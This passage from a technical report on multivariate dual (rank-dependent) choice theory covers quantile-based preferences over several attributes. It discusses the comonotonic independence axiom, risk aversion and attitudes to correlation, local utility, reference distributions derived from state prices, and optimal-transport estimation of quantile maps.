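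For one important class of weights, γ never falls when payments rise. Let φ(u) = c − αu, where c is a fixed vector, the number α ≥ 0 is the same for all attributes, and the weights are non-negative. Then γ(X) is the smallest value of E[X·W] over all random vectors W distributed as φ(U). Since W is never negative, paying more in some state cannot lower any of these expectations, or their minimum. This is essentially a result of Ekeland and colleagues, who show that if μ is supported on the positive orthant, ρ_μ never falls when amounts rise in every attribute and state. They call this a weak form of monotonicity because it compares prospects state by state. For a law-invariant functional, however, it is equivalent to respecting the usual order, since two prospects ranked by that order can be rearranged so that one pays at least as much as the other in every state.

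A risk-averse decision maker's weights must belong to this class, so the anomaly affects only decision makers who are not risk averse. The person who prefers A to B is not risk averse, because no single α fits the weights on both attributes. This person may look risk averse because the weights on the first attribute fall with u₁, but the weights on the second are constant.

### Independence for someone who holds two currencies

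When A and B are random amounts, the μ-quantile function of (A, 0), a payment of A dollars and no euros, depends only on u₁, and that of (0, B), a payment of B euros and no dollars, depends only on u₂. With μ uniform on the square, U₁ and U₂ are independent, so the two prospects are μ-comonotonic exactly when A and B are independent. Under the axiom, adding an independent euro payment therefore never reverses a preference between two comonotonic dollar payments. The axiom does not cover a euro payment that always arrives together with the dollars.

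Whether the axiom is reasonable depends on how the holder regards the currencies. Suppose someone exchanges euros for dollars at par and applies the univariate dual theory to the total, with f(q) = q². Let A and B be independent coin tosses that each pay 0 or 1, A in dollars and B in euros. This person finds A as good as 25 cents for certain. Mixing each half-and-half with B gives (A/2, B/2), which is worth 0.3125, and (1/8, B/2), which is worth only 0.25, because the euro toss diversifies the dollar toss but not the sure 25 cents. This preference violates the axiom. Someone who spends dollars in one country and euros in another, and never converts them, may see no such diversification and accept the axiom.

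Changing the reference μ changes which payments the axiom applies to. If A and B have continuous distributions, (A, 0) and (0, B) are μ-comonotonic exactly when A and B have the same copula as U₁ and U₂. With a normal reference whose coordinates have correlation 0.5, the axiom applies to dollar and euro payments with that copula, and no longer to independent ones. The choice of μ therefore specifies which dependence between the currencies the holder regards as offering no hedge. Someone who sees the currencies as close substitutes needs a reference concentrated near the diagonal.

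The choice has large consequences. With the uniform reference and the weights (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂), two independent coin tosses are worth 0.25, less than either Split or Joint. This decision maker would therefore pay to replace the independent tosses with dollars and euros that arrive together, or with dollars and euros that arrive in opposite states. Few people would describe their attitude to two currencies this way, and someone who finds it odd should reject this combination of μ and φ.

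### How persuasive the axiom is

Under expected utility, a decision maker has to specify one function of d variables, the utility of a bundle. With a weighted sum of quantiles, the decision maker has to specify a reference distribution μ, up to a shift and a rescaling, and d weight functions, each of d variables. Risk aversion reduces the weight functions to a few constants, but the decision maker still has to choose μ.

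For single payments, we can tell whether two prospects are comonotonic by looking at what they pay in each state, so we can test the independence axiom without knowing anything about the person. Even for single payments, the evidence is mixed. In *Comonotonic Independence*, Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994) tested the version of the axiom that underlies rank-dependent utility. That version is known to do better than full independence in the classic counterexamples to expected utility, but in their more general choice problems it did no better, contrary to their expectations.

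For vectors, any such test also requires us to know μ. A risk-averse person cannot avoid this problem by accepting the axiom for several references. Their γ is additive only for μ-comonotonic prospects, so they could accept the axiom for another reference ν only if every ν-comonotonic pair were also μ-comonotonic. By the result of Ekeland and colleagues on changes of reference, this is possible only if ν is a shifted and rescaled copy of μ.

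The link with efficient risk sharing does not determine which μ to use either. In the theorem of Carlier and colleagues, the agents' shares in an efficient allocation are gradient maps of a common random vector, whose distribution can differ between allocations. This is a good reason to define comonotonicity by gradient maps, but not for an individual to apply the independence axiom with one particular μ. The axiom therefore has to be justified by what μ means for that person.

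## Risk aversion and attitudes to correlation between attributes

For single payments, a risk-averse decision maker under the dual theory can have any weights that do not increase with rank. With two or more attributes, risk aversion fixes the weights almost completely once the reference distribution μ is given. The choice of μ then determines whether the decision maker prefers attributes that are high in the same states or in different ones, a preference that does not exist for single payments.

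### The concave order for vectors

As for single payments, X is above Y in the *concave order* if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every concave function u, which now depends on all d attributes. Linear functions and their negatives are both concave, so the two prospects must have the same mean. Galichon and Henry list four equivalent conditions. (They state the definition itself for bounded concave functions, but on the whole of d-dimensional space these are all constant.)

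1. Y is a mean-preserving spread of X, where the noise is now a vector.
2. ρ_μ(X) ≤ ρ_μ(Y) for every reference distribution μ.
3. X is an average of rearrangements of Y, or a limit of such averages. A rearrangement of Y is a prospect with the same distribution that may pay in different states.
4. Every law-invariant concave functional that is upper semicontinuous gives X at least as high a value as Y.

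For example, Sure is above Split because it is the average of Split and Split′.

A theorem of Strassen shows that the definition is equivalent to condition 1. The rest of the proof shows that each condition implies the next and that condition 4 implies the definition. Suppose Y = X + noise, and let U be the vector with distribution μ that maximizes E[X·U]. If X has a density, U is a function of X, so the noise adds nothing to E[Y·U]. Hence ρ_μ(X) = E[X·U] = E[Y·U] ≤ ρ_μ(Y), which is condition 2. If condition 3 failed, a separation theorem would give a random vector Z for which E[Z·X] exceeds the largest value of E[Z·Y′] over all rearrangements Y′ of Y. Condition 2 would then fail with the distribution of Z as the reference. Condition 3 implies condition 4 because a concave functional is at least as large at an average of rearrangements as at the rearrangements themselves. Expected concave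 utility is one such functional, so condition 4 implies the definition.

Wiesel and Zhang (2022), in *An optimal transport based characterization of convex order*, prove the equivalence with condition 2 without assuming densities or second moments, and show that references with bounded support are enough. They credit an earlier version to Carlier in 2008, which they think few people noticed because he used the French word "balayée" for the order. The main step is short. Let u be a concave utility function, let f = −u, and take the distribution of ∇f(X) as the reference ν. By the inequality for convex conjugates,

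ρ_ν(X) = E[f(X)] + E[f\*(∇f(X))] and ρ_ν(Y) ≤ E[f(Y)] + E[f\*(∇f(X))].

Subtracting gives E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] ≥ ρ_ν(Y) − ρ_ν(X). So to check that a particular expected-utility maximiser prefers X, we need only one reference, the distribution of their marginal utilities at X with the sign reversed.

### Why risk aversion implies no attitude to correlation

The concave order does not rank Split and Joint. The concave function −(x₁ − x₂)² has expected value −1 for Split and 0 for Joint, while −(x₁ + x₂ − 1)² has expected value 0 for Split and −1 for Joint.

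The order never ranks two prospects that differ only in how their attributes depend on each other. Suppose Y = X + noise and each attribute has the same distribution in Y as in X. Because the noise is uncorrelated with X, each attribute's variance in Y is its variance in X plus the variance of its noise. The attribute has the same variance in both, so its noise must be zero. Risk aversion is therefore compatible with any attitude to correlation.

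Under expected utility, the attitude to correlation depends on the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂. Suppose that in one coin toss a person loses k units of one attribute or k units of the other, and in a second the person loses k units of both or nothing. The person prefers the first toss from every starting point if and only if the cross-derivative is never positive. This is the simplest case of a general theorem by Jokung, which Xie, Wu and Zou (2026) recall in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*. Starting from (1,1) with k = 1, the first toss is Split and the second is Joint. The functions √(x₁ + x₂), √x₁ + √x₂ and √(x₁x₂) are all concave, but their cross-derivatives are negative, zero and positive respectively.

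Some authors combine the two attitudes in one definition. *Multivariate risk aversion*, which Richard introduced in 1975, requires all second partial derivatives of u to be non-positive, including the cross-derivatives. *Multivariate utility maximization with proportional transaction costs* (2008) notes that this differs from concavity in two or more dimensions. Its example is Cobb–Douglas functions such as √(x₁x₂), which are concave but have a positive cross-derivative. Conversely, the function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, for amounts between 0 and 1, satisfies Richard's condition but is not concave. Its expected value is 1 for Split, 0.75 for Sure and 0.5 for Joint, so a person with this utility prefers the risky Split to its mean, Sure. In this report, "risk averse" always refers to the concave order.

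### The weights of a risk-averse decision maker

Galichon and Henry's second theorem concerns preferences that satisfy the axioms of the multivariate dual theory. It states that in two or more dimensions the following are equivalent:

- The decision maker is risk averse.
- The decision maker has a *taste for diversification*: if X and Y are equally good, then λX + (1 − λ)Y is at least as good as either, for every λ between 0 and 1.
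- The weights are φ(u) = c − αu for some fixed vector c and some number α ≥ 0.

They require α > 0, which leaves out risk neutrality. The value of a prospect is then

γ(X) = c·E[X] − αρ_μ(X).

So μ determines the preferences of a risk-averse decision maker up to the scale α and the linear term c·E[X].

A decision maker can fail to be risk averse even if the weight on each attribute falls as its own coordinate rises. Let μ be uniform on the unit square and let the weights be φ(u) = (1 − u₁, 1/2). Consider a prospect that pays (1,1) or (0,1), each with probability 1/2. Replacing (1,1) with a coin toss between (1,2) and (1,0) gives a mean-preserving spread. The original prospect has value 0.625 and the spread about 0.635, so this decision maker prefers the riskier one.

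This is because the original prospect pays its unit of the first attribute where u₁ > 1/2, the half of the square where the weights on that attribute are lowest. The spread bends the boundary of this region, because (1,2) is assigned to points with large u₂ and (1,0) to points with small u₂. The new region still covers half the square, but the weights on the first attribute are higher there. The weight on the second attribute is constant, so the decision maker does not mind the added risk in that attribute.

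### Outline of the proof

The taste for diversification is the easiest place to start. Let Z and D be the prospect and the derivative from the proof of the representation theorem, so that γ(X) = E[D·Q_X(U)] for every X.

1. Adding a sure bundle to a prospect changes γ by a fixed amount, so we can make any two prospects equally good by adding a sure bundle to one of them. The taste for diversification therefore implies that γ is concave.
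2. A concave function lies below its tangent. Hence γ(Z + kX′) ≤ γ(Z) + kE[D·X′] for every prospect X′ and every k > 0. Dividing by k and letting k grow gives γ(X′) ≤ E[D·X′].
3. If X′ is a rearrangement of X, then γ(X′) = γ(X), so E[D·X′] ≥ γ(X). The arrangement Q_X(U) attains this bound. Therefore γ(X) is the smallest value of E[D·X′] over all rearrangements X′ of X.
4. It follows that −D has the highest possible correlation with Q_X(U) for every X. In particular, this holds for SU, where S is any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. So −D is the gradient of a convex function of U, and also the gradient of a convex function of SU.
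5. As in the proof that comonotonicity depends on μ, the matrix of second derivatives of the function of U must commute with every S. It is therefore a constant multiple α of the identity matrix, so −D = αU − c.

Conversely, if φ(u) = c − αu, then γ(X) = c·E[X] − αρ_μ(X). Since ρ_μ is convex, γ is concave, so the decision maker prefers to diversify. Condition 2 for the concave order implies that the decision maker is also risk averse.

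The preprint does not fully prove the remaining step, that risk aversion implies the taste for diversification. Galichon and Henry say it follows from the equivalent forms of the concave order, but condition 3 covers only averages of rearrangements of a single prospect. Their derivation of the affine weights uses only such averages, though it also assumes that γ has the derivative φ(U) at every Q_X(U), which is false at sure bundles, where γ has kinks.

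For single payments, a preference for even limited forms of diversification implies some risk aversion. *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (2026) shows that a preference for combining exchangeable risks, as in pooling similar assets, implies aversion to all mean-preserving spreads. A preference for combining risks that move in opposite directions, as in buying insurance, implies only that the decision maker prefers receiving the mean of a prospect for certain to the prospect itself.

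### How the freedom moves from φ to μ

Let W = c − αU be the random vector of weights. Recall that with weights of this form, the value of a prospect is

γ(X) = min { E[X·W′] : W′ distributed as W }.

At the minimum, large payments are paired with small weights as far as possible. The same formula holds for single payments, with W = φ(U) for any nonincreasing φ. So in every dimension, a risk-averse decision maker of this kind corresponds to a distribution of weights.

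For single payments, changing the distribution of the weights W doesn't affect comonotonicity, so we can keep U uniform on [0,1] and choose φ to produce any distribution of weights. With several attributes, a result of Ekeland and colleagues on changes of reference implies that any change in the distribution of W other than a shift and a rescaling makes the independence axiom apply to different prospects, and so changes μ. Two risk-averse people with the same μ can therefore differ only in α and c.

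The weights must also be non-negative, which restricts μ. If α > 0 and U₁ has no upper bound, then c₁ − αU₁ is sometimes negative, and the decision maker would turn down a free payment of max(0, U₁ − k) units of the first attribute for any k > c₁/α. A normal distribution has no upper bound, so using one as the reference distribution can only approximate the preferences of a risk-averse person who accepts free payments.

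### Split, Joint and the dependence between the weights

Let W₁ and W₂ each be uniform on [0,1], and let U = −W, so that c = 0 and α = 1. Then Sure is worth 1/2, regardless of how W₁ and W₂ depend on each other.

Split pays one unit of one attribute in every state, so its value is lowest when it pays the attribute with the smaller weight. If W₁ and W₂ are equally likely to be the smaller one, this gives

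γ(Split) = E[min(W₁, W₂)].

Joint pays both attributes in half of the states, so its value is the expected value of W₁ + W₂ over the half where this sum is lowest. The table also includes the two independent coin tosses.

| Dependence between W₁ and W₂ | Split | Independent coin tosses | Joint | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₂ tends to W₁ | 1/2 | 5/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
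| W₂ tends to 1 − W₁ | 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The values in the top and bottom rows are limits, because W has no density when one weight is a function of the other. But intermediate cases behave similarly. For example, if W is uniformly distributed over the lower-left and upper-right quarters of the unit square, Split is worth 5/12 and Joint is worth 1/4.

The decision maker in the top row is *correlation averse* and prefers Split to Joint. When W₁ and W₂ are almost equal, a dollar and a euro have nearly the same weight in every state, so only their total matters. Split always pays a total of 1, so it is almost riskless. The decision maker in the bottom row likes correlation. When W₂ is almost 1 − W₁, X·W is close to X₂ + (X₁ − X₂)W₁, so the risk comes mainly from the difference between the two attributes. Joint always pays equal amounts of both, so its value is close to that of Sure.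 All of these decision makers are risk averse and exchange the attributes one for one under certainty.

The decision maker in the middle row is correlation neutral in the sense of being indifferent between Split and Joint. But this person values the independent coin tosses less than either, so they are neutral only about the sign of the correlation. Ekeland and colleagues give a formula that shows the same pattern for normal prospects. If the reference is standard normal and the attributes of X have mean zero, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r, then

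ρ_μ(X) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁σ₂√(1 − r²)).

With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, this is 2 when r = 0 and about 1.41 when r is 1 or −1. Since ρ_μ enters γ with a minus sign, the decision maker likes independent attributes least.

This reflects a general property of risk-averse preferences in the dual theory. E[X·W] is the sum of E[X₁W₁] and E[X₂W₂]. Given the separate distributions of the attributes, γ(X) is lowest if one arrangement minimises both terms at once. For continuous attributes, this happens only when X₁ and X₂ have the same copula as U₁ and U₂. The decision maker therefore most dislikes the dependence that μ has. For example, if the reference is normal with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, ρ_μ for normal prospects with unit variances rises from 1 at r = −1 to 2 at r = 0.5, then falls to 1.73 at r = 1. This decision maker is correlation averse up to r = 0.5 and likes more correlation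 after that. No μ with a density makes a risk-averse decision maker with α > 0 indifferent to all changes in dependence.

This flexibility also matters for social evaluation, where Galichon and Henry note that attributes may be complements as well as substitutes.

### Local utility

An expected-utility maximiser uses one utility function for all prospects. In 1982 Mark Machina showed that smooth preferences of other kinds behave like expected utility for small changes in a prospect, with a utility function that depends on the starting point. Suppose Φ(F) is the value of a prospect with distribution F. The *local utility function* at F is the function ℓ for which moving a small probability t from F to another distribution G changes the value by approximately

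t × (expected value of ℓ under G − expected value of ℓ under F).

For risk-averse dual preferences, we can derive ℓ from transport duality. The inequality for convex conjugates, which showed that μ-quantile maps are optimal, gives

ρ_μ(X) = min { E[V(U)] + E[V\*(X)] : V convex }.

When the distribution of X changes slightly, the best V changes too, but this has no first-order effect because V already minimises the expression. Only the direct effect through E[V\*(X)] remains. Since γ(X) = c·E[X] − αρ_μ(X), the local utility function is

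ℓ(x) = c·x − αV\*(x),

where ∇V is the μ-quantile function of X. Galichon and Henry derive this formula for φ(u) = −u. The conjugate V\* is convex, so ℓ is concave. Where V\* is differentiable, the gradient of ℓ at an outcome x = Q_X(u) is c − αu, which is the weight φ(u). The weights are therefore marginal utilities in the neighbourhood of X. For a single payment with μ uniform on [0,1] and φ(u) = 1 − u, the marginal local utility is 1 − F_X(x), the probability that the payment exceeds x.

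The table shows the local utility functions for μ uniform on the unit square, weights (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂) and non-negative amounts.

| Starting point | Local utility ℓ(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| Sure | min(x₁, 1/2) + min(x₂, 1/2) |
| Split | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) |
| Joint | min(x₁, x₂, 1) |
| Independent coin tosses | ½ min(x₁, 1) + ½ min(x₂, 1) |

This decision maker, from the middle row of the previous table, treats the attributes as perfect substitutes up to a total of 1 when evaluating small changes to Split, but as useful only together when evaluating small changes to Joint. Moving a small probability from Joint's outcomes to (1,0) and (0,1) therefore lowers the value, and so does moving a small probability from Split's outcomes to (1,1) and (0,0).

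Safra and Segal proved that anyone who is indifferent to all increases in correlation has an additive local utility function, ℓ₁(x₁) + ℓ₂(x₂), at every starting point. The functions for Split and Joint are not additive, which confirms that indifference between these two prospects is a much weaker condition than indifference to all increases in correlation.

### Risk aversion and concave local utility

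Charpentier, Galichon and Henry (2021), in *Local Utility and Multivariate Risk Aversion*, extend Machina's main result to vectors. They assume that Φ is continuous under weak convergence and has a local utility function at every distribution. Dual preferences satisfy the continuity assumption only if payments are bounded. Under these assumptions, the following are equivalent:

- The decision maker is risk averse.
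- The local utility function at every distribution is concave.
- Replacing one branch of a compound lottery by its mean never makes the lottery worse.

Concave local utility implies the last property for the following reason. If a lottery has a branch that pays the mean of some prospect for certain, we can replace the sure payment with the prospect gradually, moving a little probability at a time. At each step, the value changes in proportion to the expected local utility of the prospect minus the local utility of its mean, and this difference is never positive by Jensen's inequality. Conversely, if Φ has this property for branches with very small probability, the local utility of a prospect's mean is always at least the prospect's expected local utility, so ℓ is concave.

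Charpentier and colleagues use a theorem of Elton and Hill to get from single branches to all risk reductions. By this theorem, a prospect that is less risky than another is a limit of prospects obtained from the riskier one by repeatedly taking some of the probability in a region and concentrating it at the region's mean. Each step replaces one branch of a lottery by its mean.

A working version of Charpentier, Galichon and Henry (2012) instead builds up the noise in small random steps. If the noise in one step has covariance matrix Σ, the value changes by half the expected trace of the product of Σ and the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. If ℓ curved upwards in some direction, a little noise in that direction would raise the value.

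### Comparing two people's risk aversion

Quiggin found that ordinary mean-preserving spreads do not coherently rank people by risk aversion when those people weight outcomes by rank. He used a narrower class of spreads, which Charpentier and colleagues generalise to vectors. They call Y *more dispersed* than X if Q_Y − Q_X is the gradient of a convex function. This holds exactly when Y has the same distribution as X + Z for some prospect Z that is μ-comonotonic with X and therefore does not hedge it.

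Suppose Anna and Ben both value prospects by weighted sums of μ-quantiles, with the same μ. Anna is *more risk averse* than Ben if she weakly prefers X to Y whenever Y is more dispersed than X and Ben is indifferent between them. Such a Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where X and Z are μ-comonotonic. Both value functions are additive for μ-comonotonic prospects, so Ben is indifferent between X and Y exactly when Z is worth zero to him. Anna is therefore more risk averse if and only if every prospect that is worth zero to Ben is worth zero or less to her. By the same argument, a person dislikes every increase in dispersion that preserves the mean if and only if they prefer the mean of each prospect to the prospect itself.

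If Anna is more risk averse than Ben, they must trade off the attributes at the same rates under certainty. This is because when a sure bundle that gives up some of one attribute for another is worth zero to Ben, both the bundle and its negative must be worth zero or less to Anna, so the bundle is worth exactly zero to her too. If both people are risk averse and we scale their weights to have the same averages, Anna is more risk averse exactly when her α is at least as large as Ben's.

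If Anna and Ben have different reference distributions, we can compare their certainty equivalents instead, again assuming equal average weights. Anna's certainty equivalent is at most Ben's for every prospect if and only if her weight vector W is a mean-preserving spread of his. This follows from condition 2 for the concave order, with the roles of prospect and reference exchanged.

Many risk-averse people cannot be ranked in this way. If a correlation-averse person's W₁ and W₂ are almost equal, that person values Split at nearly 1/2 and Joint at about 1/4. Someone with independent weights values both at 1/3. The first person therefore demands a larger discount for Joint, and the second demands a larger one for Split. The marginal distributions of W₁ and W₂ are the same for both people and only the dependence differs, so neither weight vector is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

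## Choosing the reference distribution and estimating the quantile map

Risk-averse people with different reference distributions μ rank many prospects differently, so anyone applying the theory must choose a particular μ. Galichon and Henry relate μ to market prices. Statisticians, who use the same quantile maps to describe data, usually choose a μ with convenient symmetries.

### Deriving μ from market prices

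Galichon and Henry place a risk-averse decision maker who follows the dual theory in a market where any prospect X costs E[X·ξ], where the random vector ξ is the *state-price density*. If the attributes are dollars and euros, ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the prices of a dollar and a euro in each state, per unit of probability. The decision maker can exchange their endowment for any prospect that costs the same.

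1. At the best affordable prospect X, no small change H with zero cost can raise the value.
2. Such a change alters the value by approximately E[∇ℓ(X)·H], where ℓ is the local utility function at X. This is zero whenever E[H·ξ] = 0 only if ∇ℓ(X) = λξ for some number λ.
3. For these preferences ∇ℓ(X) = c − αU, where U has distribution μ and X = Q_X(U). Hence λξ = c − αU.

So μ is the distribution of the negated state-price density, rescaled and shifted. U₁ is high in the states where dollars are cheap.

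Under this interpretation, a normal μ would make some prices negative, which is another reason to avoid it. If people can exchange e dollars for a euro, then ξ₂ = eξ₁ in each state. When e is the same in every state, ξ lies on a line and μ has no density, as we would expect for perfect substitutes. The more e varies between states, the further μ spreads from the line.

### What the price argument assumes

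The argument requires an equilibrium in which people can buy any prospect at linear prices and someone with exactly these preferences takes part. That person's final holding X must also have a density, because otherwise ℓ may have kinks at X.

The last condition matters because prices reveal the μ of a person who bears enough risk but may reveal nothing about someone who is fully insured. Galichon and Henry present their result as an extension of a well-known one, that the state-price density is constant if a risk-neutral person takes part. Suppose a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse one share a market and would trade the attributes at the same rates under certainty. If the risk-neutral person can bear all the risk, the risk-averse person buys a sure bundle and ξ is constant. But the risk-averse person's μ has a density, so it cannot be the distribution of a constant.

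The prices also don't determine what this person buys. Let μ be uniform on the unit square, with weights (1 − u₁, 1 − u₂) and prices ξ = (1 − U₁, 1 − U₂). If Split pays each attribute where that attribute is cheaper, its cost and value are both 1/3. Sure's cost and value are both 1/2. Every μ-quantile map of this U gives the same value per unit of cost.

### Choosing μ without a market

This result is little help to someone choosing alone, because market prices reflect other people's preferences and many attributes, such as clean air, have no state prices. Without a reference distribution μ, a person who is merely risk averse can use only the concave order, which leaves most pairs of random vectors unranked.

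But a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms can find their own μ by answering simple questions about gambles that pay a fixed bundle v with probability p and nothing otherwise. With random weights W = c − αU, the value of such a gamble is the total of v·W over the fraction p of states where v·W is lowest. The values for all p determine the distribution of v·W, as in the univariate dual theory. Repeating this for every v, including bundles that give up one attribute for another, determines the joint distribution of W and hence μ.

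For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether someone must swap a euro for a dollar. If W₁ and W₂ are nearly equal, the toss is worth almost zero. If they are independent and uniform on [0,1], it is worth −1/6. Adding a sure euro to the toss gives Split, which is worth 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 in the independent case. We can test whether the person's preferences satisfy the axioms by asking about other gambles.

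### The cube, the ball and the normal distribution

Ekeland and colleagues compute quantiles with μ uniform on the unit cube, as do Galichon and Henry in their guide. Galichon and Henry credit this definition to Chernozhukov and colleagues, whose leading case is instead the *spherical uniform* distribution on the unit ball. A vector with this distribution has a length uniform on [0,1] and, independently, a direction uniform over all directions. Chernozhukov and colleagues mention the uniform distribution on the cube and the standard normal distribution as alternatives.

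| Reference | Quantiles split by attribute if the attributes are independent | Quantile map rotates with the prospect | Weights c − αu can all be non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the cube | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spherical uniform | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
| Standard normal | Yes | Yes | No |

If the reference distribution is uniform on the cube, each coordinate of U is uniform on [0,1] and can be read as an ordinary probability level. The quantile map then depends on the choice of axes, which is a defect when the axes are arbitrary, as with positions in space. This matters less in a theory of choice, where the axes are the attributes and a rotation that mixes dollars with euros rarely means anything. The standard normal has the advantage of giving a closed formula for the quantile map of normal prospects.

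Reflecting one coordinate about its mean turns Split into Joint but leaves all three reference distributions unchanged. As we saw for the cube, a risk-averse person is therefore indifferent between Split and Joint, and values two independent coin tosses less than either. With the cube, the discount from the mean is 1.5 times as large for the independent tosses as for Split, and with the other two distributions it is about 1.41 times as large. So choosing one of these distributions for convenience also means choosing an attitude to correlation.

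### Extreme outcomes and good outcomes

In *Distribution and Quantile Functions, Ranks, and Signs in dimension d*, Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) argue that "left" and "right" lose their meaning in two or more dimensions, so an order should run from the centre outwards. With the spherical uniform reference, the *centre-outward rank* of an outcome x is the length of the vector u with Q_X(u) = x. Outcomes with rank at most τ have total probability τ.

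Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the idea with 9,999 observations that form a banana shape. Tukey's halfspace depth, an older measure of how central a point is, always has convex contours, and its deepest point here lies near the edge of the banana. The contours from optimal transport follow the banana's shape.

These ranks are useful for statistical tests because they are *distribution-free*. If we match n independent observations from one density to n fixed reference points, all n! matchings are equally likely, whatever the density. We can therefore calculate a test's critical values without knowing the distribution. Ranks computed separately for each attribute do not have this property when the attributes are dependent. Galichon and Henry's guide describes tests by Deb and Sen that are also distribution-free but use reference points in the cube instead of the ball.

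A centre-outward rank measures how unusual an outcome is, so very good and very bad outcomes can both have high ranks. With one attribute the rank is |2F_X(x) − 1|, so the best 5% and the worst 5% of outcomes all have ranks of at least 0.9. With two independent standard normal attributes, (2,2) and (−2,−2) both have rank 0.98, although the first gives more of both attributes. A decision maker can still use the ball as a reference, because the weights c − αu depend on the direction of u as well as its length.

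### Matching two samples

To compute a μ-quantile map from data, we can draw as many reference points from μ as there are observed outcomes and pair each point with a different outcome so that the sum of the scalar products is as large as possible. This is the *assignment problem*. The table gives the scalar products for three reference points and three outcomes.

| Reference point | (9,2) | (5,5) | (1,7) |
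|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 8.8 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| (0.1, 0.6) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The best of the six pairings matches (5,5) with (0.8, 0.8), (9,2) with (0.7, 0.2) and (1,7) with (0.1, 0.6), and the inner products sum to 19. Choosing the largest inner product first would pair (9,2) with (0.8, 0.8) and lead to a total of 17.6.

We can confirm this without listing all the pairings by treating the reference points as buyers and charging 1 for (9,2) and nothing for the other outcomes. Each buyer's best choice is then the outcome the pairing gives them, with net values of 8.0, 5.7 and 4.3. No pairing can have a total value above 8.0 + 5.7 + 4.3 + 1 = 19.

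Listing every pairing of outcomes with reference points soon becomes impossible as the number of outcomes n grows, but the standard Hungarian and auction algorithms need only about n³ operations. Hallin and colleagues could handle samples of 20,000 in two dimensions. Fahli and Galichon recall the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which implies that dividing an outcome among several reference points cannot improve the total.

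### Dividing the reference region into cells

Since we know μ, we do not have to sample from it. The *semi-discrete* method finds the constants b_k in V(u) = max_k (u·x_k − b_k) directly. We can treat b_k as the price of outcome x_k, and the outcome's region, or *cell*, as the points u that choose it at these prices. If x_k has probability π_k, the right prices minimise

E[V(U)] + Σ_k π_k b_k.

The derivative with respect to b_k is π_k minus the probability of cell k. We therefore raise the price b_k if the cell is too large and lower it if the cell is too small. Ekeland and colleagues call this a "tâtonnement", after Walras's account of how markets reach equilibrium prices. With a positive step, their printed update has the wrong sign and would enlarge cells that are already too large.

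For example, let μ be uniform on the unit square, and let a prospect pay (1,0) with probability 1/4 and (0,1) with probability 3/4. Fix the price of (0,1) at zero and let b be the price of (1,0). The cell of (1,0) is the triangle where u₁ − u₂ > b, with area (1 − b)²/2. At b = 0 the area is 0.5, which exceeds the required probability by 0.25. Repeatedly raising b by the excess gives b = 0.25, 0.281 and 0.290, with areas 0.281, 0.258 and 0.252. The exact price is 0.293.

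With many attributes, the difficulty is computing the volumes of the cells. Ekeland and colleagues show results for 7 and 27 outcomes in two dimensions.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

For large problems, *entropic regularisation* is often faster. It lets each reference point divide its mass among several outcomes and subtracts ε times Σ π_ij log π_ij from the objective, where π_ij is the mass that goes from reference point i to outcome j. The penalty favours spreading the mass out. The solution has the form

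π_ij = a_i exp(u_i·x_j/ε) b_j,

so we only have to find the factors a_i and b_j. *Sinkhorn's algorithm* starts with the table of exponentials, rescales each row to the required total, then each column, and repeats.

In the three-point example with ε = 1, the reference point (0.8, 0.8) sends 51% of its mass to (5,5), 31% to (9,2) and 18% to (1,7). With ε = 0.1, it sends about 99.9% to (5,5), but the largest exponential is then about 10³⁸, close to the limit of single-precision arithmetic. Fahli and Galichon note that there is no standard value of ε, because only its size relative to the scalar products matters.

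Analysts usually turn the result into a map by taking the average outcome at each reference point. For (0.8, 0.8) and ε = 1, this average is (5.5, 4.4), which is not one of the prospect's possible payments. Averaging removes risk, so the estimated prospect is above the true one in the concave order, and a risk-averse person who relies on the estimate will overvalue the prospect.

### How fast the estimates improve

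Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the estimated maps converge uniformly on compact sets inside the region where the true map is defined. Hallin and colleagues prove uniform convergence for centre-outward ranks without assuming that the payments have finite moments.

The speed of convergence depends on the number of attributes d, the sample size n and the smoothness of the map. Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps*, survey results for the expected squared distance between the estimated and true maps, averaged over μ. The simplest estimator matches two samples and gives every other point u the outcome of the nearest sampled reference point. If V is smooth and strongly convex, and the distributions have slightly more than four finite moments, the error for d ≥ 5 is at most of order

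n^(−2/d) log n.

Smoother distributions allow faster rates. If both densities have s derivatives and are positive on a known, regular region, there are estimators with errors of order

- 1/n for d = 1,
- (log n)/n for d = 2,
- n^(−2(s+1)/(2s+d)) for d ≥ 3.

Galichon and Henry's guide (2026) gives older rates with an additional factor of (log n)² for d ≥ 3. The newer result removes this factor and matches the best possible rate. (The guide counts the derivatives of the map rather than those of the densities, so its s is larger by one.)

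With five attributes, halving the typical error takes 32 times as much data with the nearest-neighbour estimator, or 8 times as much if s = 2 and we use an estimator that exploits this, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten attributes, the figures are 1,024 and about 25. With one attribute, halving the error takes 4 times as much data.

These rates do not apply to prospects such as Split, whose maps jump from one outcome to another. For an arbitrary bounded prospect and a well-behaved, known μ, Balakrishnan and colleagues derive a bound of order n^(−1/(3d)) for d ≥ 5, but nobody knows whether the inequality behind it can be improved. The bound is very loose for simple prospects. To estimate Split's map, we only have to estimate the probability of (1,0). An error in that estimate shifts one boundary, and the map's expected squared error is about 0.8/√n.

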